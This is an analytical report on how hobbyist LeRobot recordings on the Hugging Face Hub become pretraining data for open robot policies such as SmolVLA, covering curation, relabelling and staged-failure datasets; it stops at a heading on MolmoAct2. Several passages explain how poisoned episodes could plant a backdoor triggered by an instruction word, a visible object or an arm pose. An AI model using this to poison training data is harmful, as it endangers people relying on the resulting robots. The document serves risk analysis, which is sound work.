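# Community-uploaded LeRobot datasets as training data for open robot policies

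## How a hobbyist's recording becomes training data

The company Hugging Face develops LeRobot, an open-source software library for recording robot data and for training and running the models that control robots. Owners of cheap robot arms use LeRobot to record small tasks, such as moving a cube into a box, and upload the recordings to the Hugging Face Hub, a public site where any registered user can publish datasets and models. A set of recordings that an individual or group uploads this way is called a community dataset.

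Model builders gather these datasets into large collections and use them to train policies, which are models that turn what a robot senses into its next movements. Hugging Face's SmolVLA (June 2025) was an early example, and *MolmoAct2* (2026) later pooled 1,222 community datasets from 377 users. Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images, a text instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output actions.

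### The arms

Most community datasets come from two closely related arms, the SO-100 and the SO-101. Their designs are public, so anyone with a 3D printer can make the structural parts. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about €225 for one arm and €550 for a two-armed version. ALOHA, a two-armed platform common in research labs, costs about €21,000.

Each arm has six degrees of freedom, counting the gripper. The base turns, the shoulder lifts, the elbow bends, the wrist bends and rolls, and the gripper opens and closes, so six numbers describe the arm's whole posture.

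A person usually records a demonstration by leader-follower teleoperation, using two robot arms. They move one arm, the leader, by hand, and the other, the follower, copies it. Many times a second, LeRobot reads the leader's six joint positions and sends them to the follower as a command. The dataset stores those six numbers as the "action" at that moment and the follower's measured position as the "state", along with footage of the scene from one or more cameras.

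### One recording, from cube to upload

Suppose a student wants a robot that puts a cube in a box. After connecting the arms and cameras, they run a command along these lines (a real one also lists the USB ports and camera settings):

```
lerobot-record \
  --robot.type=so101_follower \
  --teleop.type=so101_leader \
  --dataset.repo_id=student/cube-in-box \
  --dataset.num_episodes=50 \
  --dataset.single_task="Put the cube in the box"
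```

An episode is one recorded attempt at the task. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, the default session has 50 episodes of up to 60 seconds, with 60 seconds after each to put the cube back. The person recording can press one arrow key to end an episode early and another to discard it and try again, so they make the first decision about which attempts to keep. Hugging Face suggests at least 50 episodes for a first task, ten for each starting position of the object, with the cameras fixed and the grasping motion consistent. Owners of an SO-101 can avoid the command line by using LeLab, a Hugging Face browser tool in which they type a task description and a number of episodes.

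When the session ends, LeRobot uploads the dataset to the student's page on the Hub, unless they switched that off, and tags it "LeRobot" so that others can find it. The folder looks roughly like this:

```
cube-in-box/
  meta/info.json       frame rate, robot type, names and shapes of the fields
  meta/stats.json      mean, spread, minimum and maximum of each field
  meta/tasks.parquet   the task text, with a number for each task
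  meta/episodes/       length, task and file position of each episode
  data/                tables with one row per frame: state, action, time
  videos/              MP4 video from each camera
```

The tables are in Parquet, a compressed format for large tables. At 30 frames a second, a 15-second episode fills 450 rows, and 50 such episodes fill 22,500. Hugging Face's course page *LeRobotDataset* describes the metadata as a map to the rest of the dataset, because training code uses it to find where each episode starts and which instruction belongs to it.

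Contributors can type whatever they like for the task text, the dataset's name and the camera names. The command normally sets the robot type, but Cadene and colleagues counted 2,370 datasets whose robot type was "unknown". The description page can be almost empty. For instance, the Hub user capstone53 published a dataset named "2026" with a 146-byte description file containing only a few tags and a sentence crediting LeRobot.

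Even casually written task text matters. In a guide for companies, Hugging Face (2026) warned that this text ends up in the prompt of every policy trained on the data.

The recording software saves the tables and videos as ordinary files on the contributor's computer. The tutorial gives a separate command for uploading a local folder by hand, and a contributor could edit the folder first, so a dataset in valid LeRobot format does not prove that a robot ever made the movements in it. The movements may also come from a trained policy rather than a person, because the same recording command can log a policy's test runs. In the tutorial, only a dataset name starting with "eval" identifies these runs.

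Uploads from before and after autumn 2025 differ in layout. In format v2.1, every episode had its own Parquet file and its own video files. Format v3.0, which arrived with the release that Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.4.0* announced in October 2025, packs many episodes into each file and records the boundaries between them in the metadata. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* explains that fewer, larger files load faster and that training code can stream them from the Hub without downloading the whole dataset. A converter merges the old files and writes the new metadata. The new layout makes checking by hand a little more awkward, because a reviewer needs the metadata, or a viewer that reads it, to find an episode within a larger file.

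### Learning by copying

Policies of this sort learn by imitation. Cadene and colleagues describe the aim as a probability distribution over actions given the robot's situation, *p*(*a*|*s*). For a VLA, one can write the training goal as finding the parameters θ that maximise

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

The sum runs over every frame *t* in the training data. *I* stands for the camera images, ℓ for the text instruction, *q* for the joint state and *a* for the recorded action, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that action. In practice, LeRobot's imitation policies predict a short run of upcoming actions instead of a single one, and SmolVLA uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into actions step by step and has a different loss function. In each case, the target is still the recorded action. No term in the sum measures whether the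 cube reached the box, so training treats every recorded action as correct. If an episode's text reads "put the cube in the box" while the arm sweeps the cube onto the floor, training makes the policy more likely to sweep when it gets that instruction.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the builder trains a policy on a large mixed corpus, which can include pooled community datasets. In fine-tuning, someone (often a different person) continues the training on a small set of episodes for one robot or one task. The student with the cube could skip pretraining, since Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a small single-task policy, can work well with as few as 50 real demonstrations. But ACT needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Starting from a pretrained policy should give the student more flexibility, but it means depending on recordings by hundreds of strangers.

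That dependence makes data poisoning possible. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data to change what the trained model does. The crude version makes a policy worse at everything, which its owner would probably notice. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data, is harder to spot because it appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. For a VLA, the trigger can enter through any of the three inputs in the formula, as a word in the instruction, an object in view of the camera or a certain pose of the arm.

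Suppose that in 5 of the student's 50 episodes a red mug stands beside the box, and in those 5 the arm drops the cube outside. The poisoning rate, the share of training episodes that are poisoned, is 10% in this dataset but about one in 8,000 in a pool of 40,000 episodes. Even this small share could matter because, as the formula shows, the policy learns actions *conditional* on what it sees. If red mugs are rare in the rest of the pool, those 5 episodes may be most of its evidence about what to do when one appears. Experiments are needed to find how few poisoned episodes are enough in practice.

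The same formula applies to honest mistakes. Identical mislabelled episodes have the same effect on training whether they come from a beginner or an attacker. However, an attacker can choose errors that reinforce each other, while a beginner's are more likely to be scattered.

### How much data there is

By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared more than 16,000 datasets in LeRobot format, according to Cadene and colleagues. Most of these datasets are small, and over half came from the SO-100 (5,161) or the SO-101 (3,965).

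| Robot | Datasets | Episodes | Episodes per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SO-100 | 5,161 | 78,510 | 15 |
| SO-101 | 3,965 | 58,299 | 15 |
| Franka Panda (research arm) | 588 | 926,776 | 1,576 |

Dataset sizes vary widely around the averages in the last column. Still, an average of 15 episodes is far below the 50 that Hugging Face recommends, which suggests that many uploads are first tries or quick tests. The Panda figures reflect large collection projects at research institutions, whose data people have since converted to the LeRobot format. Hobby arms dominate the Hub by number of datasets but account for a small share of its episodes.

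Later counts cover all robotics datasets and do not count those for the SO arms separately. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) reported 1,145 robotics datasets on the Hub in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) repeated these figures in its spring survey of open-source AI. Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) put the number at 60,000 by mid-2026. *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article from December, reported that the company's autumn survey showed fifteenfold growth in a year.

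The surveys probably counted different things, since an increase from about 27,000 to 60,000 is roughly a doubling, which is hard to reconcile with a fifteenfold rise even allowing for the different dates. The upward trend is clear enough, but the most popular data still comes from institutions. The two robotics datasets with the most downloads in the month before the autumn survey came from the robot maker AgiBot and from Peking University, with over 900,000 downloads each.

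### The "ImageNet of robotics"

*LeRobot Community Datasets*, a Hugging Face blog post from May 2025, makes the case for community uploads by comparison with ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that helped drive progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Robots cope badly with unfamiliar rooms and objects, which the post attributes more to data than to model design. Most robot datasets come from academic labs, where a few people record under controlled conditions, and even a corpus of millions of demonstrations lacks variety if one source dominates it. ImageNet's makers could collect photographs that were already on the internet, whereas robot data exists only if somebody owns a robot and spends time moving it. Cheap arms and automatic uploads are meant to spread that work over thousands of homes and classrooms.

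The argument is plausible, but the post supports it with charts of growing uploads and gives no results from robots. A thousand recordings of a cube being put into a box, on a thousand similar desks, might add less variety than you would expect from the number of contributors.

The post is also frank about the state of the uploads. While building an automatic curation pipeline, the LeRobot team had found:

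- task texts that were empty, too short to be useful ("Hold", "Up") or leftover placeholders ("task desc");
- a camera name, "images.laptop", that meant a view of the whole scene in some datasets and a view from the gripper in others;
- episodes only one or a few frames long, and datasets whose owners had deleted files without updating the index;
- different numbers of action or state values for the same model of robot.

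The accompanying checklist seems meant to address these faults. It recommends two camera views if possible and steady video at about 30 frames a second, with a resolution of at least 640 by 480. The leader arm and the operator's hands should stay out of the picture. Camera names should describe a position ("images.top", "images.wrist.left"), and the task text should state the goal in 25 to 50 characters.

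The checklist is only advice for hobbyists. For companies that arrange a release with the LeRobot team, Hugging Face promised in its August 2026 guide to review the repository structure, format, description pages and metadata while the data is still private. An ordinary recording is uploaded as soon as the session ends, and anyone who later wants to train on such recordings has to sort through them. In May 2025, Hugging Face suggested that a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and writes text, could supply missing task descriptions, although the company thought a description by the dataset's own author was still better.

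## How SmolVLA's builders chose and relabelled 481 datasets

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the policy, describes a pretraining set of 481 community datasets with about 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. At 30 frames a second, that is roughly 98 hours of robot time, with an average episode of 15 seconds. The set is small for a VLA, since OpenVLA, an earlier open policy, learned from about a million episodes.

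All the data was meant to come from one type of robot arm, the SO-100. Shukor and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations, and a reply on the paper's discussion page confirms it. Using a single type of arm made the datasets much easier to pool, because the six numbers in an action should refer to the same six joints in every dataset. The builders still had to repair the messy task texts and camera names before training.

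### Choosing the datasets

Shukor and colleagues name four selection criteria: the type of robot, the number of episodes, overall data quality and "frame coverage". They do not define the last two or give a cut-off for any of the four. The LeRobot team had complained about episodes only a few frames long, and frame coverage might refer to that problem, but this is a guess.

Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*, the description page of a published collection of 128 datasets from 55 contributors, gives a slightly different list, which includes frame rate, a minimum number of episodes and "some qualitative assessment of video qualities". It also names the tool the team used, FilterLeRobotData.

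FilterLeRobotData is a small web app. On its opening page, *Application to filter & analyze LeRobot datasets*, users can enter one or more Hub tags to collect the matching datasets' metadata into a CSV file, or load a CSV file they already have. The page has no preset cut-offs, so users seem to choose their own.

A dataset's metadata includes its robot type, frame rate and episode count, so a builder can filter on them without playing any video. But the metadata comes from the contributor's own computer, and a builder who filters this way is trusting that it is accurate.

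Judging video quality means looking at the footage. The v1 collection alone has 22,065 videos, about two per episode, totalling some 93 hours. In slides about the project, Shukor and colleagues say one or two people worked on it. They may have watched everything, but it seems more likely that they looked at a few clips per dataset.

SmolVLA's builders had help from Alexandre Chapin. The tool is on the Hub under the account Beegbrain, which belongs to him according to its profile page. The SmolVLA paper thanks him for work on the datasets, and in *Weekly Robotics June #1* (2025), a blog post written on the day of SmolVLA's release, he says he helped build the curated subset. He adds that curating by hand takes a huge amount of time and cannot keep up with the growth in uploads.

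Hugging Face's *VLAb*, a software kit for repeating SmolVLA's pretraining, directs users to two collections, v1 and v2. Hugging Face describes the data in the kit as "almost exact".

| Collection | Datasets | Episodes | Frames | Episodes per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA, as in the paper | 481 | 22,900 | 10.6 million | 48 |
| Community Dataset v1 | 128 | 11,132 | 5.1 million | 87 |
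| Community Dataset v2 | 340 | 6,300 | 5.0 million | 19 |
| v1 and v2 together | 468 | 17,400 | 10.1 million | 37 |

The v2 datasets average between 18 and 19 episodes, so at least one has 18 or fewer. If v2 was part of the training set, as the kit implies, any minimum for the whole set was at most 18 episodes, well below the 50 that Hugging Face recommends for a first task. The builders may have used a stricter minimum for v1 only. The v1 datasets average 30.4 frames a second, so some must run faster than 30, and the filter cannot have required exactly 30.

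The two collections together are 13 datasets and about 5,500 episodes short of the paper's figures, but only half a million frames short. If the 13 missing datasets explained the whole gap, they would average more than 400 episodes of about three seconds each. That is possible, but the team may equally have trimmed or recounted some datasets before releasing them.

The builders also do not say how many datasets they started from, so it is unclear how selective they were. Palma (2026), in *The physical AI data loop*, puts the number of robotics datasets on the Hub at about 1,000 in early 2025. Although uploads were growing quickly that spring and some names in SmolVLA's list include dates in April, 481 could still be a large share of the SO-100 datasets that existed at the time.

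### Writing new task texts

Many task descriptions were missing, vague or placeholders. A VLA needs this text to select the right task. With a lemon, a cup and a bowl on the table, the camera images alone do not specify which object to pick up.

Shukor and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an openly available VLM from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters, to replace the task texts. For each dataset, they gave the model some representative frames and the original task text. They do not say how many frames they used or how they picked them.

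The paper includes the full prompt, which starts with the current task description exactly as the contributor typed it. This is followed by an instruction to write one very short, clear and complete sentence about what the robot arm does, in at most 30 characters. The sentence should begin with a verb such as "Pick", "Place" or "Open", and the prompt includes two examples to imitate.

Here is an invented illustration of how a bad label could become a usable one:

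```
Original text:    task desc
Sampled frames:   gripper above a lemon
                  lemon in the gripper
                  lemon lying in a bowl
New text:         Put the lemon in the bowl   (25 characters)
```

The new text is clearly better than the old one, but the character limit could remove a word the policy needs. Suppose there were two bowls on the table, and the arm always chose the green one. "Put the lemon in the green bowl" has 31 characters, one over the limit. Qwen could have produced a shorter wording or exceeded the limit, but the easiest way to comply would be to drop "green".

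The limit is so tight that one of the prompt's own examples, "Pick up the cube and place it in the box", exceeds it at 40 characters. Hugging Face's checklist for contributors recommends 25 to 50 characters, so a text that follows the checklist may well be too long for the prompt. When the builders tested SmolVLA on sorting cubes by colour, the instruction took 67 characters because it had to name the right-hand box for one cube and the left-hand box for the other. A policy pretrained mostly on very short instructions must learn to use these details during fine-tuning.

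The paper describes the relabelling as one new sentence per dataset, so each sentence covers about 48 episodes on average. This works well if every episode shows the same task. If the robot moves a red cube in half of a dataset's episodes and a blue one in the other half, a shared label must either be vague or be wrong for half of them. A mistake by Qwen would also affect every episode in the dataset.

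The prompt also gave Qwen no way to mark a dataset as unclear or to report that the arm did something different from what the contributor wrote. Qwen had to produce a sentence, with the contributor's text as a guide. That helps when an honest contributor has written a good description, but a misleading description would influence the output just as much.

Shukor and colleagues give no error rate for Qwen's labels, and they do not compare policies trained with the old and new texts. Chapin had tried several VLMs on similar data, including Qwen models, and called the early results promising but with "plenty of failures". His remark suggests that SmolVLA's final labels likely contained some errors, though he was not referring to those labels.

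Many community datasets show one task in one scene, so a policy could learn to recognise the scene and ignore the words. Wrong labels would then do little damage during pretraining, but the policy would also learn little about language from correct ones. The paper has no experiment that tests whether this happens.

### Did people check the labels?

Hugging Face's team writes on the v1 page that it "manually curated the task descriptions for this subset", but the paper and the slides mention only annotation by a VLM.

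The two accounts are compatible if the VLM relabelled the whole set and people then corrected the v1 part. The VLAb documentation fits this reading, since it describes v1 as having "manually verified" task descriptions but does not say this about v2. People may instead have written the v1 descriptions themselves and used Qwen only for the rest. None of these documents shows which happened.

The manual work seems to have covered 128 datasets. These are about a quarter of the 481 but hold nearly half of the episodes, so checking them first would have been a sensible use of limited time. The remaining episodes probably went into training with labels that people had checked only briefly or not at all.

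An outsider could at least roughly estimate the error rate of the published labels. The v1 collection keeps each contributor's dataset in a separate folder, so one could compare its task texts with the original uploads, where these still exist, and then watch a sample of the videos to see which text is right.

### Sorting out the cameras

The camera names also needed fixing. Shukor and colleagues found that "images.laptop" could refer to a view from above, from the side or from the robot's wrist.

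This matters because SmolVLA receives its images in a fixed order. When the arm moves down towards a cube, an overhead camera shows the gripper approaching a stationary cube, while a wrist camera shows the cube growing and the gripper staying still. If the first image is sometimes one view and sometimes the other, the policy has to identify the view before it can learn anything about the movement. The order is probably its main clue apart from the image itself, because the default configuration in *Add SmolVLA (#1175)*, the code change that added the policy to LeRobot, puts no special markers around the images.

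The builders manually assigned each camera to a standard view type. The top view became OBS_IMAGE_1, the wrist view OBS_IMAGE_2 and the side view OBS_IMAGE_3. Where a dataset had more cameras, they kept the order but dropped the unused views during training. If each dataset had about two cameras, the job would have required nearly a thousand assignments.

Shukor and colleagues report that inconsistent camera names harmed pretraining and that a consistent order helped, but they give no figures for these effects and no error rate for the mapping. Hugging Face had described this kind of manual work as "time-consuming and error-prone" a month earlier, so a few cameras may well have been swapped. A swapped camera is harder to notice than a missing file because training still runs without an error.

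Anyone who fine-tunes SmolVLA now has to do a small version of the same task. Hugging Face explains in LeRobot's documentation how to supply a "rename map", a list that matches a new dataset's camera names to those the policy expects.

### What the training could change

SmolVLA has about 450 million parameters. Most of them belong to SmolVLM-2, a small VLM that Hugging Face had already trained on images and text. The remaining parameters, roughly 100 million, make up the "action expert", which produces the movements.

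At each step, SmolVLM-2 takes in the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions. It compresses each image into 64 tokens (the units the model processes) and the joint positions into one. The builders kept only the first 16 of the 32 layers in its language model to make it faster. The action expert uses the resulting features to output a "chunk" of 50 actions, which is just under two seconds of movement at 30 frames a second.

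The action expert learns by flow matching. During training, the builders mix a recorded chunk *A* with random noise ε:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher τ means less noise. The action expert *v* sees this mixture along with the features *o* from SmolVLM-2, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the recording. Training reduces the squared error:

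$$\left\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (\varepsilon - A) \right\|^2$$

When the robot is running, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in ten small steps, leaving a chunk of actions.

The builders trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 256, which comes to 51.2 million training examples. If they sampled evenly from the pool's 10.6 million frames, each frame would be the starting point for almost five examples, and a 15-second episode would supply more than 2,000. Since each example covers 50 actions, most recorded actions would appear in the target over 200 times.

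The builders kept SmolVLM-2's parameters frozen throughout pretraining. According to the paper, they trained only the action expert, but the layer that turns joint positions into a token is also new, so they presumably trained it too. Community data therefore could not change how the model recognises a lemon or interprets the word "bowl".

Freezing the VLM limits the influence of a bad upload, but perhaps not by much. SmolVLM-2 had never controlled a robot, so the pretrained policy learned nearly everything about moving an arm from the 481 datasets. A backdoor also does not need to change how the VLM processes images. In the earlier red mug example, SmolVLM-2 may already produce different features when the mug is in view, and the action expert would only have to connect those features with the wrong movement. Freezing the VLM saves computation, but there is little reason to treat it as a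 defence.

Freezing SmolVLM-2 can also limit the benefits of good data. Shukor and colleagues note that the model was trained mainly to read documents and text in images, and they are unsure whether this is the best preparation for robotics. If its features miss a small detail, such as the exact edge of a transparent box, more demonstrations may not help the action expert find it.

### How much each step mattered

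The paper compares SmolVLA with and without pretraining on the community data, and the pretrained version does much better. Because this comparison tests the 481 datasets only as a whole, it doesn't show whether the filtering, the new task texts or the camera mapping made a difference, or whether a larger and messier pool would have worked just as well.

The paper also reports many ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, on model design choices such as the number of layers and the length of a chunk. The builders ran these on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, generally without pretraining on robot data, so the results provide no evidence about the curation. The team may have unpublished results. On the discussion page, a reader who had asked one of the authors reported that the team had trained more than 100 models. Another reader asked about bottlenecks in the curation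 and got no answer there.

Hugging Face disclosed more about how it filtered a later pooled collection. *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* describes cutting the collection from 851 datasets to 791. The team removed 15 to 20 because video files were missing and another 10 to 15 because data types were inconsistent. These reasons explain only about half of the 60 removals, but Shukor and colleagues give no count of rejected datasets for SmolVLA.

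The reasons for removal in v3 are all technical. The team was looking for datasets that crashed the training code, and it kept many with unusual frame rates because training could continue. A dataset with complete files but a misleading demonstration would not have crashed the code. SmolVLA's builders did look at some of the videos, but without their cut-offs or a list of rejected datasets, the list of accepted datasets is the best available evidence of how strict they were.

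## What the published dataset lists show was let in

In an appendix, Shukor and colleagues list the datasets they used to train SmolVLA. Each entry is a Hub account followed by a dataset name, such as "pierfabre/cow". The paper puts the total at 481, but a manual count of the appendix comes to 532. The extra 51 may be candidates that the builders dropped before training, or the 481 may be out of date. An outsider therefore can't be certain that any particular dataset on the list was used in training.

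Most of the names are typical of hobbyists and students stacking cubes, sorting fruit and moving chess pieces, but forty-two stand out.

| Names in the appendix | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Ending in "_anomaly", all from the user kantine | 10 |
| Ending in "_error", all from the user sixpigs1 | 6 |
| Ending in "_cropped_resized" | 17 |
| Containing "reward" | 18 |
| Total, counting nine overlaps once | 42 |

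If the builders had dropped all 42 before training, the list would still be nine names too long.

### Failures that people recorded on purpose

The ten "_anomaly" datasets cover ten tasks, including pouring coffee, setting a table and soldering. For each dataset, the list includes another with the same name but ending in "_expert".

The same account later published a collection for research on detecting robot failures. According to kantine's *BotFails*, it has the same ten tasks and matching folder names. The 178 "_expert" episodes give a detector examples of normal work, and the 144 "_anomaly" episodes test whether it detects that something is wrong.

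*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), the paper accompanying BotFails, separates anomalies from failures. Someone walking past in the background is an anomaly, but the robot can carry on, whereas spilling the cup is a failure. The failures in BotFails were almost certainly staged, since a person controlled the arm in these recordings. When Rolland and colleagues recorded a trained policy for comparison, they got fewer types of failure, which they attributed to their lack of control over what the policy did.

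The six "_error" datasets probably have a similar origin. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes 480 failed attempts at six real-world tasks, which people recorded with an SO-100 arm. Each of sixpigs1's six dataset names corresponds to a task in the paper, including unusual ones such as pulling a cube with a tool and inserting a cylinder. The paper does not mention the account, so the link is an inference from the matching names and robot.

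Ye and colleagues sort failures into six types, such as skipping a step, choosing the wrong object or failing to close the gripper far enough. They used the recordings to test a VLM that explains what went wrong and suggests a correction. They collected a separate 100 demonstrations per task to train the policy that this VLM supervised.

Both groups labelled their failures clearly and kept them apart from the good demonstrations. They weren't acting maliciously and had no reason to expect that someone would train a policy to copy the failures.

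Readers also can't tell much about individual episodes from the dataset names. BotFails includes harmless anomalies, and even in a failed episode the arm may move correctly until it spills the coffee. A dataset called "cube" could contain many episodes in which the arm drops the cube.

If kantine's original uploads contained the same 144 test episodes as BotFails, those episodes made up roughly 0.6% of SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes. If sixpigs1's datasets contained all 480 failures in RoboFAC, those failures made up about another 2.1%.

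### How relabelling could help or hurt

Because training treats every recorded action as correct, the task texts that Qwen rewrote matter especially for failed episodes.

Suppose the contributor's text is "Put the green cube in the box", but the arm picks up the red cube. If Qwen relies on the images, it may write "Put the red cube in the box", which turns the failure into a good demonstration. If it relies on the contributor's text, the policy learns to fetch the red cube when asked for the green one.

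Other failures are harder to fix with a new label. When the gripper closes too loosely and the cube slips out, "Pick up the cube" is still the natural description of what the arm was doing. Qwen also wrote only one sentence per dataset, so a dataset with several kinds of failure would get the same label for all of them.

For kantine's tasks, the policy would at least train on the "_expert" version too. Sixpigs1's only listed dataset without "_error" in its name shows a cube being put in a box. For the other five tasks, any successful examples would have to come from other contributors.

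*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a later paper on failure detection, evaluates its method on four of the ten BotFails tasks. If someone built a failure detector on top of SmolVLA and tested it the same way, SmolVLA might already have been trained on the test episodes.

### Copies and data for other purposes

The 17 "_cropped_resized" datasets appear to be copies of earlier recordings with the images trimmed and shrunk. For 15 of them, the appendix also lists the original. If the builders sampled frames evenly, each of those recordings would appear in training about twice as often as one listed only once. The crop might make the policy slightly less sensitive to framing, but the arm's movements would be the same in both copies.

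There may be other duplicates. "chess_game_001_blue_stereo" appears under two accounts, Chojins and bensprenger, and "sweep_tissue_cube" appears under Beegbrain and lirislab. These could be copies or separate recordings of the same task, and comparing the joint positions would show which.

The 18 datasets with "reward" in their names appear to have been recorded to train a reward model, which estimates from images whether a robot has succeeded. Such a model generally needs training examples of both success and failure, so some of these episodes may end with the cube in the wrong place. Half of the 18 are cropped copies.

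The builders said they used only SO-100 data, but other names on the list raise doubts about which robot was used. "Ashton3/lerobot-aloha" suggests the two-armed ALOHA. Several names mention two arms, which would normally mean twelve numbers per action instead of six. "Winster/so100_sim" may be a simulation. Any of these names could be misleading, and each dataset's metadata would be a better guide.

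### Oversight or choice?

The builders may have wanted some of this material. Shukor and colleagues argue that community data is valuable for pretraining partly because it contains noisy demonstrations and varied surroundings. The list includes several datasets whose names suggest deliberate variety, such as "guess_who_lighting" and "team2-guess_who_so100_edge_case".

Someone very likely noticed the names, too. The builders assigned every camera to a view by hand, so someone presumably opened each dataset. Fourteen of the 17 cropped copies come from the account aractingi, and Michel Aractingi is one of the paper's authors. If the account is his, someone on the team knew what those recordings were for.

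But one can value noise without wanting staged failures. A beginner who needs three tries to grasp a lemon is still trying to grasp it, and the policy may learn something useful from the recovery, whereas someone who spills coffee to test an alarm is demonstrating the spill. The paper does not discuss failed episodes or mark them for training. Cropped copies also add little variety.

An early version of the user kantine's Hugging Face profile page listed five datasets, including "so100_kapla_tower6", a recording of a tower of wooden blocks, and its "_anomaly" partner. Of these two, only the first is in SmolVLA's appendix. So the builders left out one anomaly dataset and let in ten others, which is odd if they had a rule either for or against failures.

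They most likely had no such rule. Their filters covered criteria such as robot type, episode count and video quality, and a well-filmed failure passes all of these. A tag search could have caught some of these failures, since the page for kantine's *domotic_setTheTable_expert* carries the tag "anomaly_detection" even though it is the normal half of the pair.

The builders were probably stricter with Community Dataset v1, the part whose task texts they checked by hand. Hugging Face lists the top ten contributors to v1, and the tenth supplied four datasets. The account kantine is not on that list, so it has at most four datasets in v1, compared with 27 in the appendix. At least six of the ten anomaly datasets must therefore be outside v1, where any labels Qwen wrote probably got less human attention.

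### What v3 kept

Community Dataset v3 is a separate batch that Hugging Face gathered after SmolVLA. It has 791 datasets from 235 contributors, with about 252 hours of recordings and 50,622 episodes, more than twice as many episodes as SmolVLA used.

Missing videos and incompatible data types account for only 25 to 35 of the 60 datasets that the team removed from v3. Hugging Face also reports that 16 datasets failed during conversion, but the team repaired those. Even if those 16 were among the 60 removed, 9 to 19 removals would still be unexplained.

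Where possible, the team changed the code instead of removing data. Datasets with more than three camera views caused thousands of errors, so the team limited the input to three images. When a video frame did not match its timestamp, the software used the closest frame.

Hugging Face counts 46 robot types in v3, but this count relies on contributors' metadata. "so100" and "so100_follower" are separate entries, as are "so101" and "so101_follower", so the number of different robots must be lower. These four labels cover 575 datasets, or 73% of the collection. The collection is still more varied than the SmolVLA set, with 53 two-armed datasets, 27 from mobile robots and 10 from humanoids.

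Stricter curation by an outsider gives some idea of what else might be wrong with community uploads. *Survey* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes cutting 1,242 community datasets to 981 with mechanical filters and an AI model that annotated the robot's progress frame by frame. That removed 21% of the datasets, compared with 7% for v3. The two efforts had different aims and started from different pools, and the post does not break down the reasons for removal, so the extra datasets removed did not necessarily contain bad demonstrations. The post also notes that Hugging Face has not released a v4, which leaves each builder to curate newer uploads.

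### A few accounts supply much of the data

Hugging Face lists the ten largest contributors to v1 and v3. The first row below comes from counting account names in SmolVLA's appendix.

| Collection | Datasets | From the top ten accounts | From the largest account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA appendix | 532 | 194 (36%) | 32 (6%) |
| Community Dataset v1 | 128 | 67 (52%) | 14 (11%) |
| Community Dataset v3 | 791 | 270 (34%) | 57 (7%) |

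The top ten contributors supplied a smaller share of the datasets in v3 than in v1, but v3 has many more contributors, so ten accounts are only 4% of its 235, compared with 18% of v1's 55. If every v3 contributor had supplied the same number of datasets, the top ten would have supplied about 34 instead of 270.

Some accounts probably represent many people in different places. The third-largest contributor to v3 is "LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon", with 31 datasets, and the account roboticshack has names such as "team9" and "team16" in its uploads. What looks like one project can also be split between accounts. In SmolVLA's appendix, a numbered series called "sputnik_100" appears under two accounts, duthvik and abokinala, with 26 datasets between them.

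The figures also count datasets, not episodes, so they are only a rough measure of influence on training. A contributor with two long datasets could influence training more than one with ten short ones. If the 57 datasets from shuohsuan, v3's largest contributor, were of average size, they would contain about 3,600 episodes.

The argument that community data is diverse because it comes from many homes and classrooms is weaker when a few people record many of the datasets. If one person records 30 datasets at the same desk, they will all have much the same lighting, camera angle and habits of movement. This concentration also lets a single account supply a sizeable share of a pool without looking unusual.

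### Can an outsider rebuild SmolVLA's training set?

An outsider can come close to working out which datasets were let in. Besides v1 and v2, Hugging Face provides a training configuration and a file described as a "Pretraining dataset list" in its VLAb kit. Hugging Face staff uploaded the v1 files to the company's own repository, so the copy does not change if a contributor edits or deletes the original.

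Four datasets that Hugging Face uses in its example commands, two from v1 and two from v2, appear in SmolVLA's appendix. This small check is consistent with the company's account of where the collections came from.

V1 and v2 together contain only 468 datasets, so at least 64 of the 532 named in the appendix must be missing from the release. The anomaly, error and cropped datasets could be among those missing. Checking the folder names in v1 and v2 would show which of them were released.

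The gap of about 5,500 episodes between the paper and the two collections is uncertain because the published figures for v2 contradict each other. The collection's description page, *community dataset v2*, lists 6,325 episodes in 340 datasets, which is an average of about 19 per dataset, but it gives the average as 38.1. It also lists 46.6 hours in total, which is about 0.14 hours per dataset, but gives that average as 0.28.

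Dividing each total by its average gives 166 datasets in both cases. Perhaps someone calculated the totals and averages for 166 datasets and later changed only the dataset count. In that case, v2 has more episodes than the page reports, and the true average could be well above 19. The gap in episodes might then be smaller than it looks, or v1 and v2 together might exceed the paper's total. Someone could check by counting the files.

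Even matching the numbers exactly would not guarantee the same training data. The appendix gives dataset names but no version identifiers, although the Hub keeps a history of changes to each dataset. If a contributor added or removed episodes after the builders downloaded a dataset, its name would stay the same. An outsider would also need the builders' exact task texts and camera assignments, and the 51 names to leave out. They can use the released datasets to repeat the general experiment, but not to determine whether a particular episode, such as one of the staged coffee spills, was in the data that trained SmolVLA.

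## MolmoAct2's automated filter for 1,222 community datasets

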